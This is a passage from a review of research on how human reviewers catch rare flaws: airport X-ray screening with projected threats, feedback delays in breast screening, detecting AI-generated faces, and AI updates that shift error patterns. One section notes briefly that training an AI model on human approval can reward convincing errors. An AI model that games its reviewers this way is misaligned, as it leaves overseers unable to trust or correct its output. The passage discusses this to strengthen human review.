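Projection has a better record as a measuring tool. Buser and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million projected objects seen by 728 screeners. They calculated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of the variation between screeners that reflects real differences rather than luck. It rises with the number of objects each screener sees, following a standard formula:

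new reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the old reliability and k is the factor by which the number of objects increases. In the first six months, 93 objects per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Twice as many would give 2 × 0.7 / (1 + 0.7), or about 0.82.

| Reliability | Suitable for | Objects needed, first six months | Objects needed, last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Comparing groups, or a first indication | 93 | 189 |
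| 0.8 | Decisions about individuals, as a minimum | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Decisions about individuals, ideally | 357 | 728 |

The number of objects needed doubled because nearly everyone's catch rate had risen close to the maximum, which left little difference between screeners to measure. In the last six months, 82% of the screeners had seen too few objects for their scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. An airport that chose people for retraining based on those scores would have picked some of them largely because of bad luck. Even with 100 objects, a screener who really catches 85% could easily score anywhere from 78% to 92%.

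Screeners' scores on projected objects are a useful but loose guide to how well they detect real threats. The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited objects through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of the objects in the 1,184 tests that Buser and colleagues analysed. A screener whose score on projected objects was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a catch rate of 79% to roughly 85%. Catch rates were higher for projected objects than for smuggled ones, so an airport that took the projection scores at face value would overestimate how many weapons its staff stop.

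Part of the reason may be that some projections look fake. For *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 projected images. The screeners found visible faults in 24% of them, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged 26% to show an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying openly in a tray, and 34% to have at least one of the two problems.

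At the airport where the images came from, screeners caught 88% of projected objects. If they caught all of the unrealistic third, they caught about 82% of the rest. The unrealistic images therefore raised the detection rate by at most about six percentage points, and perhaps by less, because the raters were looking for faults that a busy screener might not notice. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose, since two thirds of the images looked realistic, but they warn that screeners could start searching for signs of a projection instead of for weapons.

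Screeners can also draw the wrong conclusion from the feedback. Buser and colleagues point out that screeners who meet threats only as projections may assume a bag is safe after a message that nothing was projected, when that message should prompt them to search the bag. The researchers recommend frequent covert tests so that screeners keep expecting real threats.

### Only the flaws that someone knows how to make

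A more general objection is that planted flaws teach people to find the flaws their employer has already thought of. Becker and colleagues tested this by having students look for two rare targets, T and O, and varying the mix of planted Ts and Os. The table shows the gain in catch rate on ordinary trials, in standard deviations.

| Share of planted targets that were of this kind | Gain in catch rate |
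|---|---|
| None | −0.16 (not significant) |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| All | 0.82 |

Students got no better at finding a letter that the researchers never planted, even though they were looking for it the whole time. T and O have no features in common, so this is a severe test, but practice can also fail to transfer when the change is smaller. In an experiment described by the University of Illinois, 16 young adults got better at spotting knives in X-ray images of luggage, but their improvement did not carry over to knives of a different size.

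Other results are more encouraging. The Zurich screeners improved on bombs they had not seen in training, and the guns and knives in the 2007 burst differed from those in the later trials. Practice seems to transfer to new examples of a familiar kind, at least when the examples are varied. Becker and colleagues suggest that a mixture of guns, knives and bombs might even prepare people for weapons in general, but this is a conjecture.

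Experts also overlook unfamiliar things. Wolfe describes an experiment in which his group put a picture of a gorilla into a chest scan. Only four of the 24 radiologists searching the scan for small white nodules reported the gorilla.

Planted flaws may keep people alert, whatever they teach. Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Study Suggests Repetition of Rare Events Could Reduce Screening Mistakes* (2013) makes a similar suggestion for security guards, based on simulated video surveillance. In three of the four experiments by Becker and colleagues, students spent longer on pictures without a target when the researchers had planted targets among the trials. In the first, the time rose from 2.76 to 2.99 seconds. But the extra time did not help them find the letter that was never planted, so alertness alone may not help much with finding an unfamiliar flaw.

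The other, stronger reply is that planted flaws measure how well people review. An employer who finds that staff miss 40% of familiar flaws has learned something important, even if the miss rate for unfamiliar ones is unknown and probably higher.

Reviewers might also learn to detect unfamiliar flaws by studying sound items. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021) taught novices to recognise 14 kinds of harmless object that passengers may carry, instead of showing them weapons. The novices could then search simulated bags effectively for threats. Someone who knows what normally belongs in a bag can notice a weapon of a kind nobody has seen before. The method would be harder to apply to code or text, where a flaw is often ordinary words in the wrong place.

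### Planting flaws in text, code and AI output

The fake emails that employers send their staff are also planted flaws, but most employers send them too rarely to give anyone much practice. Sending more might only make staff more willing to flag messages, as happened in Singh and colleagues' experiment.

An employer could use this shift deliberately. If 1% of items are flawed and a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is the one a reviewer would adopt if they treated all errors alike and saw about five sound items for every flawed one. The employer would have to add 190 flawed items to every 1,000 real ones to reach that ratio, which is nearly a fifth more work. Giving misses more weight in the reviewer's score could move the threshold as far with much less work.

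Planted flaws can also help an employer estimate how many real ones get through. If reviewers catch real and planted flaws at the same rate, then

real flaws present ≈ real flaws caught / catch rate for planted flaws

A team that catches 40 real flaws and 80% of the planted ones has probably missed about ten real flaws. If planted flaws are easier to catch, as they seem to be at airports, and the team catches only 70% of the real ones, it has missed about 17.

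Another difficulty with planting flaws in real items is that people who have found one target in an image tend to miss a second, a well-documented effect that Wolfe describes. A programmer who finds a planted bug may likewise overlook a real one next to it. The airport system deals with this by removing the projected object and showing the bag again, and a code review system could similarly remove the planted bug and show the code again.

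It would also have to remove every planted bug that the reviewer missed before anyone ran the code. A projected bomb exists only on the screen, but a planted error left in a program or a medical plan could do harm. Separate practice items are safer, though they take extra time and may be easier to recognise as tests.

Someone also has to invent the planted flaws, and artificial bugs may be unrealistically obvious. Real flaws discovered only after review would make better material, because reviewers have already missed them. A library of these would still leave out every flaw that nobody has discovered.

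## What happens when outcomes arrive late, or only for some decisions?

Reviewers learn within seconds whether they caught a planted flaw, but with real flaws they often wait months for an answer, and many answers never come. By the time an outcome arrives, the reviewer may no longer remember the item. Selective feedback, which reveals the outcomes of only some decisions, can mislead a reviewer even when it arrives quickly. Breast screening has both problems. Radiologists can learn within weeks whether a woman they recalled has cancer, but if they pass a mammogram that shows a tumour, they may not find out for a year or two, or at all.

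### When a few seconds make a difference

Psychologists have studied delay mostly by having people sort pictures into two groups and telling them after each answer whether it was right. *Delayed feedback effects on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Maddox, Ashby and Bohil, 2003) compared two versions of this task, using patches of stripes that varied in width and angle. One version could be solved with a simple rule about a single feature, while the other depended on a combination of width and angle that is hard to put into words.

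Some participants got feedback half a second after answering. Others waited 2.5, 5 or 10 seconds while a similar picture filled the screen, which made it hard to keep the original in mind. The longer delays made no difference to people learning the rule. People learning the wordless pattern improved steadily with the half-second delay. With the longer delays, they showed no sign of learning, and more of them used simple rules that did not fit the task.

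In *A computational model of the temporal dynamics of plasticity in procedural learning*, Valentin, Maddox and Ashby (2014) explain this with two learning systems. One uses rules, which people can hold in working memory until the answer comes. The other learns patterns by feel and depends on dopamine, which the brain releases after a success. Dopamine strengthens the link between a picture and a response only while that link is still active, which is a few seconds at most. Their model reproduces the results well, but they chose one of its key timings to fit the data, so the fit is only modest support for the theory.

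The harm also depends on what people see while they wait. *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning* (Dunn, Newell and Kalish, 2012) found the same difference between rules and patterns when a similar picture filled the gap. When the gap was filled with a fixed image that looked less like the others, delay no longer harmed one kind of learning more than the other. The difference also shrank when people who answered wrongly were told the correct group. Valentin and colleagues read these results as showing that delay still harms pattern learning, but about half as much. On either reading, new pictures seem to cause part of the harm by interfering with the memory of the old one. This is a problem for reviewers, because they usually go straight on to another item of the same kind.

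In *Deferred feedback sharply dissociates implicit and explicit category learning*, Smith, Boomer and colleagues (2014) held back feedback until people had made several decisions. This eliminated learning of wordless patterns but left rule learning intact. In *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning*, Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with students who each made 600 decisions about either rectangles filled with dots or plain lines. The table shows their accuracy over the last 100 decisions. Ranges cover more than one experiment.

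| What determined the right answer | Pictures | Feedback after each decision | Feedback after every six |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule about one feature | Dots | 85% | 84% |
| A rule about two features | Dots | 75–76% | 72% |
| A rule about two features | Lines | 82% | 74% |
| A pattern hard to put into words | Dots | 82–84% | 70–71% |

These figures understate the harm to pattern learning, because they leave out students who were still close to guessing at the end. The figures for the experiments with dots leave out 22 of the 68 students who tried to learn the pattern with deferred feedback, compared with 6 of the 65 who got feedback at once.

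Researchers disagree about the reason. Some think deferred feedback simply harms learning more when the task is harder. This would explain why it harmed learning of the two-feature rule for lines, but not why it affected learning of the two-feature rule for dots so much less than learning of the pattern. Edmunds and colleagues conclude that neither theory easily explains all their results.

After every six decisions, students heard a high tone for each right answer and then a low tone for each wrong one. They learned how many they had got wrong but not which, and that difference matters a great deal for reviewers. Somebody testing a rule can make good use of a score out of six, but somebody learning by feel needs to know which pictures they got right. The results may therefore be due as much to students being unable to match outcomes to pictures as to the delay.

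The results suggest that late feedback is worse for reviewers who rely on a trained impression, such as a radiologist who senses that some tissue looks wrong, than for those who work through a checklist. A checklist user who learns late of a missed bug can still rewrite the question that should have caught it. But Ell, Ing and Maddox (2009), in *Criterial Noise Effects on Rule-Based Category Learning*, found that delay also harms rule learning when the task relies heavily on working memory. Writing the rules down should leave less to remember.

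After a year, rather than ten seconds, neither kind of reviewer is likely to remember the item, and the experiments don't show what happens when someone retrieves it from an archive and looks again. Even if they did remember it, reviewers would go on making the same mistake until the outcome arrived. A radiologist who sees 25 cancers a year and catches 80% of them misses five a year. If each miss took two years to come to light, the radiologist would miss about ten before learning of the first.

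### Good results from poor judgment

Selective feedback can make people confident in judgments that are no better than chance. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Einhorn and Hogarth, 1981) summarises their 1978 argument about decisions such as hiring, where nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done. The success of those hired depends partly on the employer's judgment, but also on how many applicants were good to begin with, how few the employer hires, and what happens to them afterwards.

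Suppose that 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs and 600 of them would do well. The table compares three employers.

| Employer | New staff who do well | Good applicants turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 60 of 100 | 540 of 900 |
| Chooses at random, then gives training that rescues half of those who would have failed | 80 of 100 | 540 of 900 |
| Chooses with some skill, gives no training | 75 of 100 | 525 of 900 |

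The employer who chooses at random and trains people well has the best record, and could easily attribute it to skill at spotting talent. The missing evidence, in the last column, is that 60% of the applicants this employer rejected would have done well even without the training, the same share as in the whole pool. Among the skilled employer's rejects, the share is slightly lower, at 58%.

Einhorn and Hogarth add that people find it hard to pay attention to things that did not happen. A reviewer may remember 20 catches without asking how many flaws there were to catch. Knowing about the problem doesn't necessarily solve it, because finding the truth can mean giving something up. In their example, a waiter gives better service to the customers who look likely to tip well, and those customers do tip well. To find out whether they tipped well because of the service or would have done so anyway,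 the waiter would have to serve some promising customers badly and some unpromising ones well, and might lose tips.

When flaws are rare, a long run without complaints about approved work is almost no evidence of a reviewer's skill. Suppose ten of 1,000 items are flawed, and a reviewer catches 80% of flaws with a false alarm rate of 10%. The reviewer flags 107 items, of which 99 are sound. Of the items they pass, 99.8% are sound, but the figure would still be 99.0% if they had flagged 107 items at random.

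### What people assume about the outcomes they never see

Elwin and colleagues tested the effects of selective feedback in 2007. As Ghaffarzadegan describes in *Effect of Conditional Feedback on Learning*, 64 people used four numbers about each company to predict whether it would make a profit. Half of the companies were profitable. One group made 120 predictions and learned every outcome. The other group made 240 but learned the outcome only when they selected a company. In a final test without feedback, the first group selected 52% of companies and the second selected 33%.

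Elwin and colleagues think people fill the gaps by assuming that their unseen decisions were right. Ghaffarzadegan turned this idea into a model of the decision threshold. After each error the person knows about, the threshold moves a little towards the item that caused it:

new threshold = old threshold + (evidence for the item − old threshold) / τ

A person with a larger τ adjusts more slowly. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and τ is 20. A reviewer who flags an item with evidence of 1.5 and learns that it was sound raises the threshold to 0.55. A reviewer who passes an item with evidence of −0.5 and learns that it was flawed lowers the threshold to 0.45. With full feedback, these corrections roughly balance when half the items are flawed. With selective feedback, reviewers who assume that everything they passed was sound make only the upward corrections, so they need more and more evidence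 before they flag an item.

The effect could be large. For a reviewer with a discrimination score (d′) of 1, flagging 33% of items instead of 50% would lower the catch rate from about 69% to 50%. The model can reproduce Elwin and colleagues' result with many combinations of skill and confidence, so it does not establish exactly what the participants believed. But in every combination that fits, they overestimated how often they were right when they did not see the outcome.

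The effect of selective feedback depends on how common flaws are. Stewart, Mumpower and Holzworth (2012), in *Learning to Make Selection and Detection Decisions*, ran a similar experiment in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the cases were positive. Selective feedback made people choose too few cases at 50% and 80%. At 20%, they ended up choosing about as many as people with full feedback, but took longer to get there. Overall accuracy was highest with full feedback, although the difference was small after 300 trials.

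This makes sense because, when flaws are rare, most of the errors revealed by full feedback are false alarms too. The reviewer in the example would see 99 false alarms either way, and selective feedback would hide only the two misses, so the reviewer would have nearly the same reason to become stricter about flagging. But those two misses are the only examples of flaws the reviewer can't yet detect. The Spanish radiologists studied by Molins and colleagues fit this account. Those whose teams followed up women recalled for further tests raised fewer false alarms but caught no more cancers.

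Weather forecasters are in a much better position. They know by tomorrow night whether it rained, whether they gave rain a 70% chance or a 10% chance. The forecast also doesn't change the weather, whereas training can change how a new employee turns out.

### Cancers that surface between screenings

Some cancers missed at breast screening are found later as interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Not every interval cancer is a reader's mistake, because some tumours were too small to see or grew quickly afterwards, but readers can learn from many of them what they overlooked.

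Readers could learn more from the cancers that both of them missed than from double reading. In the Dutch study by Coolen and colleagues, both readers missed 168 cancers that were found by the end of follow-up. Since two people missed each cancer, each of the 13 radiologists would have about 26 cases to learn from over 18 months of reading, compared with about six that a second reader had caught. But the radiologists would have to wait much longer for these cases, and somebody would have to trace each cancer back to the people who read the original mammogram.

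In the United States, probably fewer than 5% of facilities could do this tracing by linking their mammograms to a cancer registry, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). A woman with a missed cancer may go to a different hospital, and the clinic that missed it never finds out. These unreported misses inflate the clinic's measured catch rate. If a radiologist catches 20 of 25 cancers and the clinic hears about only two of the five misses, the catch rate appears to be 20 out of 22, or 91%, when it is really 80%.

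Federal rules required an audit in which facilities followed up suspicious mammograms, obtained any biopsy results and reviewed the figures every year. But a mammogram counted as positive under the rules only if it looked suspicious enough for a biopsy. Radiologists sent about 8% of women for more images and recommended a biopsy for only about 1.5%, so the audit could leave out most of the false alarms as well as the misses.

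This kind of audit can give a better score to a radiologist who misses more cancers. Imagine two radiologists who each read a set of mammograms that includes 25 women with cancer. The first recommends 20 biopsies, and 15 find cancer. The second recommends 60, and 22 find cancer. The first has a success rate of 75% and the second 37%, but the first missed ten cancers and the second missed three. The 2005 report notes that a radiologist who sends only obvious tumours for biopsy will score well but miss the small ones that may matter most to patients. It recommends also measuring the number of cancers found per 1,000 women to help interpret the biopsy figure.

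The gap was still there ten years later. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessing and Improving the Interpretation of Breast Images*, a summary of a 2015 workshop, describes a national database that let radiologists compare their results with those of their peers. It held more than nine million examinations but had no link to cancer registries, partly because of privacy rules, so it could not be used to calculate anyone's catch rate. The radiologist Barbara Monsees suggested using audits to measure false alarms and test sets to measure catch rates. This is sensible for radiologists who see very few cancers, although test scores are only a rough guide to performance in the clinic.

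### Do audit reports change how radiologists read?

The Netherlands audits its screening radiologists in groups, about every three years. *Applying the "positive predictive value–recall diagram" to monitor performance and provide recommendations* (Geertse, Tetteroo and colleagues, 2025) followed 12 groups that read 6.8 million mammograms between 2010 and 2019. For each group, the auditors plotted the share of women it recalled against the share of those women who had cancer. If a group fell outside the target area, they advised it to change its recall rate.

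The groups often followed the auditors' advice. Where the researchers could measure a change, the recall rate moved in the recommended direction after 17 of 24 recommendations. For women attending their first screening, it did so after only nine of 15. One group had recalled 11.1% of these women in 2013. The auditors told it in early 2015 to recall fewer, and the rate fell to about 6.4% in 2016, still above the target of 5%. They repeated the advice in 2018, but the rate did not fall further. Another group was recalling so few women that the auditors told it to recall more. It did, and its cancer detection rate was higher by 2019.

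It is hard to know how much of this the audits caused, because every group had audits and there is no comparison group. Groups receive advice when their figures are unusual, and unusual figures tend to move back towards the average anyway. The switch to digital mammography had also just raised recall rates across the country, and they might have fallen again as radiologists got used to the new images.

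A group can also change its recall rate by moving its threshold, without learning anything about cancer. In the national figures for repeat screenings, the typical group's recall rate stayed just under 2% between 2013 and 2019, while the share of recalled women who had cancer rose from 31% to 37% and the number of cancers found rose from 6.4 to 6.8 per 1,000. Radiologists may have become better at telling cancer from healthy tissue, but the cancers may also have become more common or easier to see. The diagrams leave out interval cancers, so they can't show whether radiologists improved.

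Geertse and colleagues suggest that radiologists may need individual feedback as well. Radiologists can't tell from their group's recall rate which women they themselves should have recalled, much as the students in Edmunds and colleagues' study couldn't tell from a score out of six which pictures they had got wrong.

### Looking again at the original item

The simplest remedy for delay is to show reviewers the original item together with its outcome, so they can connect the two. A hospital or software company that keeps good records can do this years later. The Australian radiologists interviewed by Tavakoli Taba and colleagues described reviewing their missed cancers this way as part of an ideal cycle of learning, though we can't tell from the interviews whether it made them better at reading images.

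A flaw looks obvious to someone who already knows where it is, so how a hospital shows radiologists their missed cases probably matters. A radiologist shown a missed tumour with an arrow pointing to it may dismiss it as a careless slip and learn nothing. It would be better to mix the old image with several normal ones and ask for a fresh judgment before revealing the outcome. If the radiologist misses the tumour again, they need to learn what it looks like. If they spot it at once, the original miss probably had more to do with attention or a strict threshold for reporting a tumour. Reviewers could also note their reasons when they pass a doubtful item, so that they can later see where their reasoning went wrong.

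### Checking a sample of approved items

An employer can correct selective feedback directly by examining some of the approved items too. If the employer picks them at random, the results also give a fair estimate of how many flaws get through. This takes only a careful checker's time and, unlike the waiter's experiment, does not require treating anyone badly.

The size of that drawback depends on how common flaws are. The table again assumes a reviewer who catches 80% of flaws and has a false alarm rate of 10%, and a checker that finds every flaw.

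| Share of items with a flaw | Approved items per 1,000 | Flaws among them | Approved items to check for each missed flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 550 | 100 | 6 |
| 10% | 830 | 20 | 42 |
| 1% | 893 | 2 | 447 |
| 0.02% | 900 | 0.04 | 22,500 |

Reviewers can learn a lot from random checks when flaws are common, but very little when flaws are very rare. The last row describes the reviewer of AI output who handles 12,500 items a year. If an employer rechecked 5% of the reviewer's approved items, it would find one missed flaw about every 40 years. The employer could still use the checks to put an upper limit on the share of approved items that are flawed. If a checker examines 300 approved items and finds no flaws, the employer can be about 95% confident that this share is below 1%.

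An employer can learn more from the same effort by checking doubtful approvals more often than confident ones. To estimate the total number of missed flaws without bias, it has to divide the flaws found in each group by the share of that group it checked, then add the results. Suppose it checks half of the doubtful approvals and finds four flaws, and checks 1% of the rest and finds one. The estimate is 4/0.5 + 1/0.01, or 108 missed flaws. This estimate is very rough, because 100 of the 108 come from a single discovery. But that discovery is valuable in itself, because the reviewer had felt sure the flaw wasn't there.

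### Experts who answer before the outcome is known

When the outcome won't be known for years, an expert's opinion can serve as early feedback. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* describes a pilot scheme in which radiologists reviewed one another's cases and every radiologist learned the results. If the reviewer disagreed with the original report, the radiologist who wrote it had to reassess the images.

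The scheme depended on busy reviewers finding time for it. They completed 1,705 of 2,241 assigned reviews (76%), and one radiologist completed only 26% of theirs. If reviewers tend to skip the slow and difficult cases, the feedback becomes selective again.

A panel of several experts should be more accurate than one colleague, but it will also teach trainees to miss the flaws it misses. Suppose a panel recognises 85 of every 100 flawed items and approves the other 15. A trainee who correctly flags one of those 15 will be told it was a false alarm. If the trainee learns to agree with the panel perfectly, the training records will show a catch rate of 100%, while the real rate is 85%.

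Panel members can reduce the problem by judging each item independently before they discuss it and by telling trainees when they disagreed. They should also treat their verdicts as provisional. A screening programme could check its panel by looking for interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed later in women whose mammograms the experts had passed. Those mammograms would be worth showing to both the trainees and the experts.

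## Can reviewers keep pace when the generator changes or adapts?

A reviewer who finds out about a flaw a year after missing it learns about the flaws the generator (the person, attacker or AI model that produces the items) was making a year ago. The generator may have started making different ones since then.

Some of these changes have nothing to do with the reviewers, as when an AI company releases a new model, but others are responses to what reviewers catch or approve. If programmers fix the cause of every bug that reviewers catch, the bugs that remain are the kinds that reviewers miss. And if a developer trains an AI model to produce work that people approve, the training can reward convincing errors as well as correct work. Most experiments in which people learn about a changing generator do not include changes caused by reviewers, and many of them use pictures of faces.

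### Faces from five generators

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, asked 524 people to tell photographs of real faces from AI-generated ones. The fakes came from five generators, and each participant saw fakes from only one of them. Three of the generators were GANs, an older design in which one network makes images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The other two were SD3.5, which makes images from a written description, and the image generator in OpenAI's GPT-5.

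After a first test, participants watched a short video about the signs of a fake and answered practice questions, with an explanation after each. The researchers randomly gave some participants a general lesson covering all five generators and the rest a shorter lesson on the generator that made their test images. Everyone then took a second test with new images. The table shows the results when participants judged one image at a time.

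| Generator | Year | Correct before the lesson | Change after general lesson | Change after specific lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57–58% | +11.1 points | +10.4 points |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 70–73% | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| SD3.5 | 2024 | 88–89% | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 75–82% | +0.6 | +11.9 |

The specific lesson was clearly better for SD3.5 and GPT-5. For the three GANs, the differences between the lessons could be due to chance.

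The signs of a fake vary by generator, which probably explains why the general lesson helped so little with the two newer ones. More than half of the SD3.5 and GPT-5 images examined looked too perfect, but none of the GAN images did. Mismatched lenses or frames appeared in more than half of the GAN faces with glasses, and in none from SD3.5 or GPT-5. People who took the general lesson had to remember signs that did not apply to the images in front of them, and some real photographs show those signs too. For SD3.5, StyleGAN3 and GPT-5, the general lesson made people significantly more likely to call a real face fake, while the specific lessons had no such significant effect.

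The study had no group without a lesson, so practice may explain part of every gain, though not the difference between the lessons. A greater limitation is that no participant learned about one generator and was then tested on another, since even the general lesson covered the generator in the test. A reviewer facing a new generator would be at a disadvantage, and a reviewer who sees a face online seldom knows which generator, if any, produced it.

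Newer generators did not always make more convincing faces. Before any lesson, people correctly judged SD3.5 images nearly nine times out of ten, but did only slightly better than guessing with images from StyleGAN2, which is four years older. The choice of real photographs may partly explain this. They came from a collection that developers used to train StyleGAN3 and that is a standard benchmark for StyleGAN faces, so the GAN fakes probably resembled them in style more than the other fakes did.

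Five months later, 342 of the participants took the second test again and judged 20 new images, a mix of real ones and ones from the same generator as before. Accuracy had not fallen significantly in any of 20 comparisons. Each comparison involved only about 34 people, so a moderate loss could have gone unnoticed, and people who remembered the lesson may have been more willing to return. Still, the result suggests forgetting is not the main problem. The lesson remained useful because the generators in the test had not changed, and Guo and colleagues warn that any fixed list of signs will soon be out of date.

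### More catches and more false alarms

Two studies from 2025 show more clearly what a short lesson changes. In the first, *Training humans for synthetic face image detection* (Rehman, Meier and colleagues), 184 people judged 32 faces, half of them fake. Halfway through, a randomly chosen group learned to examine a face region by region and look for typical faults, while the others had a coffee break.

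| | Fakes caught | Real faces called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lesson | 57% | 22% | 0.95 | +0.30 |
| After the lesson | 79% | 37% | 1.15 | −0.24 |
| Before the break | 58% | 21% | 0.99 | +0.30 |
| After the break | 58% | 22% | 1.00 | +0.29 |

Most of the change was in the decision threshold (c). Discrimination (d′), calculated here from the group averages, rose only slightly. Afterwards, the trained group's overall accuracy was only 2.8 percentage points higher than the other group's, which could be due to chance.

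When fakes are rare, such a lesson could do more harm than good. If ten of 1,000 profile pictures were fake, people with these rates would catch about two more fakes after the lesson but wrongly accuse about 146 more real people.

The averages obscure a real improvement on fakes made by a GAN, one of the two generators in the test. The other was a newer diffusion model, which makes images in a different way. People caught 25% of the GAN faces before the lesson and 63% after it. With false alarms taken into account, d′ rose from about 0.1 to 0.7. People caught 89% of the diffusion faces before and 95% after, but d′ was about 2.0 both times, so they caught more only because they were readier to call a face fake. These figures are rough because each half of the test had only four images of each kind.

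All the fake faces in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) came from StyleGAN3. The study tested ordinary participants and super-recognisers, who do exceptionally well on face-recognition tests. A five-minute lesson pointed out faults in several fakes and gave feedback on ten practice faces.

| Group | Fakes caught | d′ | c |
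|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants, no lesson | 31% | −0.49 | +0.34 |
| Ordinary participants, lesson | 51% | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Super-recognisers, no lesson | 41% | 0.02 | +0.32 |
| Super-recognisers, lesson | 64% | 0.74 | −0.02 |

A negative d′ means that people called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake. The lesson raised ordinary participants' performance from this level only to chance. Ordinary participants and super-recognisers who took the lesson also did better at picking the fake from a pair, where being more suspicious cannot help. The researchers recruited the people with and without the lesson separately, so they may have differed in other ways, although the super-recognisers who took the lesson had, if anything, slightly lower scores on the earlier face tests.

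Guo and colleagues' participants did far better with the same generator, judging 65% of single images correctly before any lesson. Gray and colleagues had excluded faces with hats or glasses, and mismatched glasses are one of the most common signs of a GAN fake. How hard a generator's fakes are to spot therefore depends heavily on which images people see, much as the choice of phishing email mattered more than the training.

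These lessons depend on visible faults. Gray and colleagues describe two earlier attempts to teach people to spot morphs, which blend two people's faces into one passport photograph. Teaching helped when the morphs had obvious faults such as blurred hair, but had no effect when only subtle signs remained. Gray and colleagues expect lessons about AI faces to become less effective as generators improve. Super-recognisers gained about as much from the lesson on AI faces as everyone else, which suggests that their advantage comes from something other than the faults it described. If so, choosing reviewers for ability may work for longer than teaching a list of faults, although even super-recognisers did no better than chance without the lesson.

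### When an update changes the errors

Some of a reviewer's knowledge is about the generator rather than the flaws, such as when an AI system tends to be wrong. People learned this in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, but an update can make such knowledge misleading. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who has learned to trust an AI system's predictions about elderly patients. The developer replaces the system with one that is more accurate overall but makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor continues to trust its predictions for these patients and may make worse decisions as a result.

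In a game that tested this, online workers saw 150 objects, each with an AI system's verdict on whether it was defective. Workers earned four cents for accepting a correct verdict and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. They could also have the right answer computed for them, which earned nothing. They could not learn to judge the objects themselves, but because they saw the result of each choice, they could learn which objects the system got wrong, such as blue squares.

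After 75 objects, the system's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors on objects the system used to get right, workers did worse, until they learned the new pattern, than workers whose system never improved.

Outdated knowledge can leave a worker earning less than a newcomer. Among 100 objects, a worker who knows exactly which 20 verdicts are wrong accepts the other 80 and earns $3.20. If the new version makes 15 errors, the worst case is that all of them fall on objects the worker has learned to trust. The worker then accepts the same 80 verdicts, of which 65 are now right and 15 wrong, and earns 20 cents. A newcomer who accepts all 100 verdicts earns $1.00.

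Bansal and colleagues measure how far an update preserves what users know with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

The compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right, so a score of 1 means the update adds no new errors. Researchers trained simple prediction models on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always more accurate overall, but compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76, so at least 24% of the cases that the first version got right became errors. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is an unusually large change, and a typical update may add fewer errors. Developers can also raise the score by adding a training penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right. Up to a point this reduces accuracy only slightly, but reaching a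 very high score reduces it noticeably.

People must also notice that a system has changed before they can relearn it. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, studied people who use face recognition to identify historical photographs. In an online experiment, participants searched for matches to eight photographs while the software switched at random between a model from 2017 and one from 2021. In a second study, ten regular users of a website for Civil War portraits kept diaries for two weeks while trying both models. Users found it hard to notice a change of model, and they formed conflicting theories about how the two differed. Mohanty and colleagues add that developers often cannot test an update for every specialised use, so they may not know what to tell users.

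People can adapt well when the goal is clear. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* reports experiments in which 3,750 participants wrote nearly 37,000 prompts (instructions to an AI model). In a task with an unambiguous goal and fixed criteria, about half of the improvement from a better model came from people changing their prompts. The effect of this adaptation varied by task. The participants were trying to get good output rather than find flaws in it, and someone who knows exactly what the result should look like can judge each attempt immediately. A reviewer who approves a subtly wrong answer gets no such signal that the model has changed.

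### When only the missed flaws remain

Reviewers' own success can also change the mix of flaws. Suppose an AI model makes two kinds of flaw equally often. Reviewers catch 90% of the easy kind and 20% of the hard kind, so they catch 55% overall. After each round, the developer fixes the cause of every flaw reviewers caught, so only the flaws they missed recur.

| Round | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Hard flaws as share of total | Overall catch rate | Flaws missed |
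|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 55% | 90 |
| 2 | 10 | 80 | 89% | 28% | 65 |
| 3 | 1 | 64 | 98% | 21% | 51 |

The catch rate falls by half in one round, although no reviewer has become worse. Discrimination seems to decline too, since d′ calculated from the overall catch rate, with a steady false alarm rate of 10%, drops from 1.41 to 0.69. This happens because the remaining flaws look more like sound work. An employer could avoid wrongly blaming the reviewers by tracking the catch rate for each kind of flaw separately, or by planting the same mix of known flaws in every round.

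Even though the catch rate falls, the outcome improves, because the number of flaws that get through drops from 90 to 51. But if an attacker replaces every failed attempt and keeps the total at 200, the same change in the mix raises that number from 90 to 158.

In the model, a developer can remove one flaw without affecting anything else. In practice, a fix may remove a family of flaws, including some that reviewers would have missed, or introduce new ones. The calculation also omits the prevalence effect. Flaws are less than half as common in the second round as in the first, so reviewers would probably miss a larger share of both kinds.

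### How many examples before the flaw disappears?

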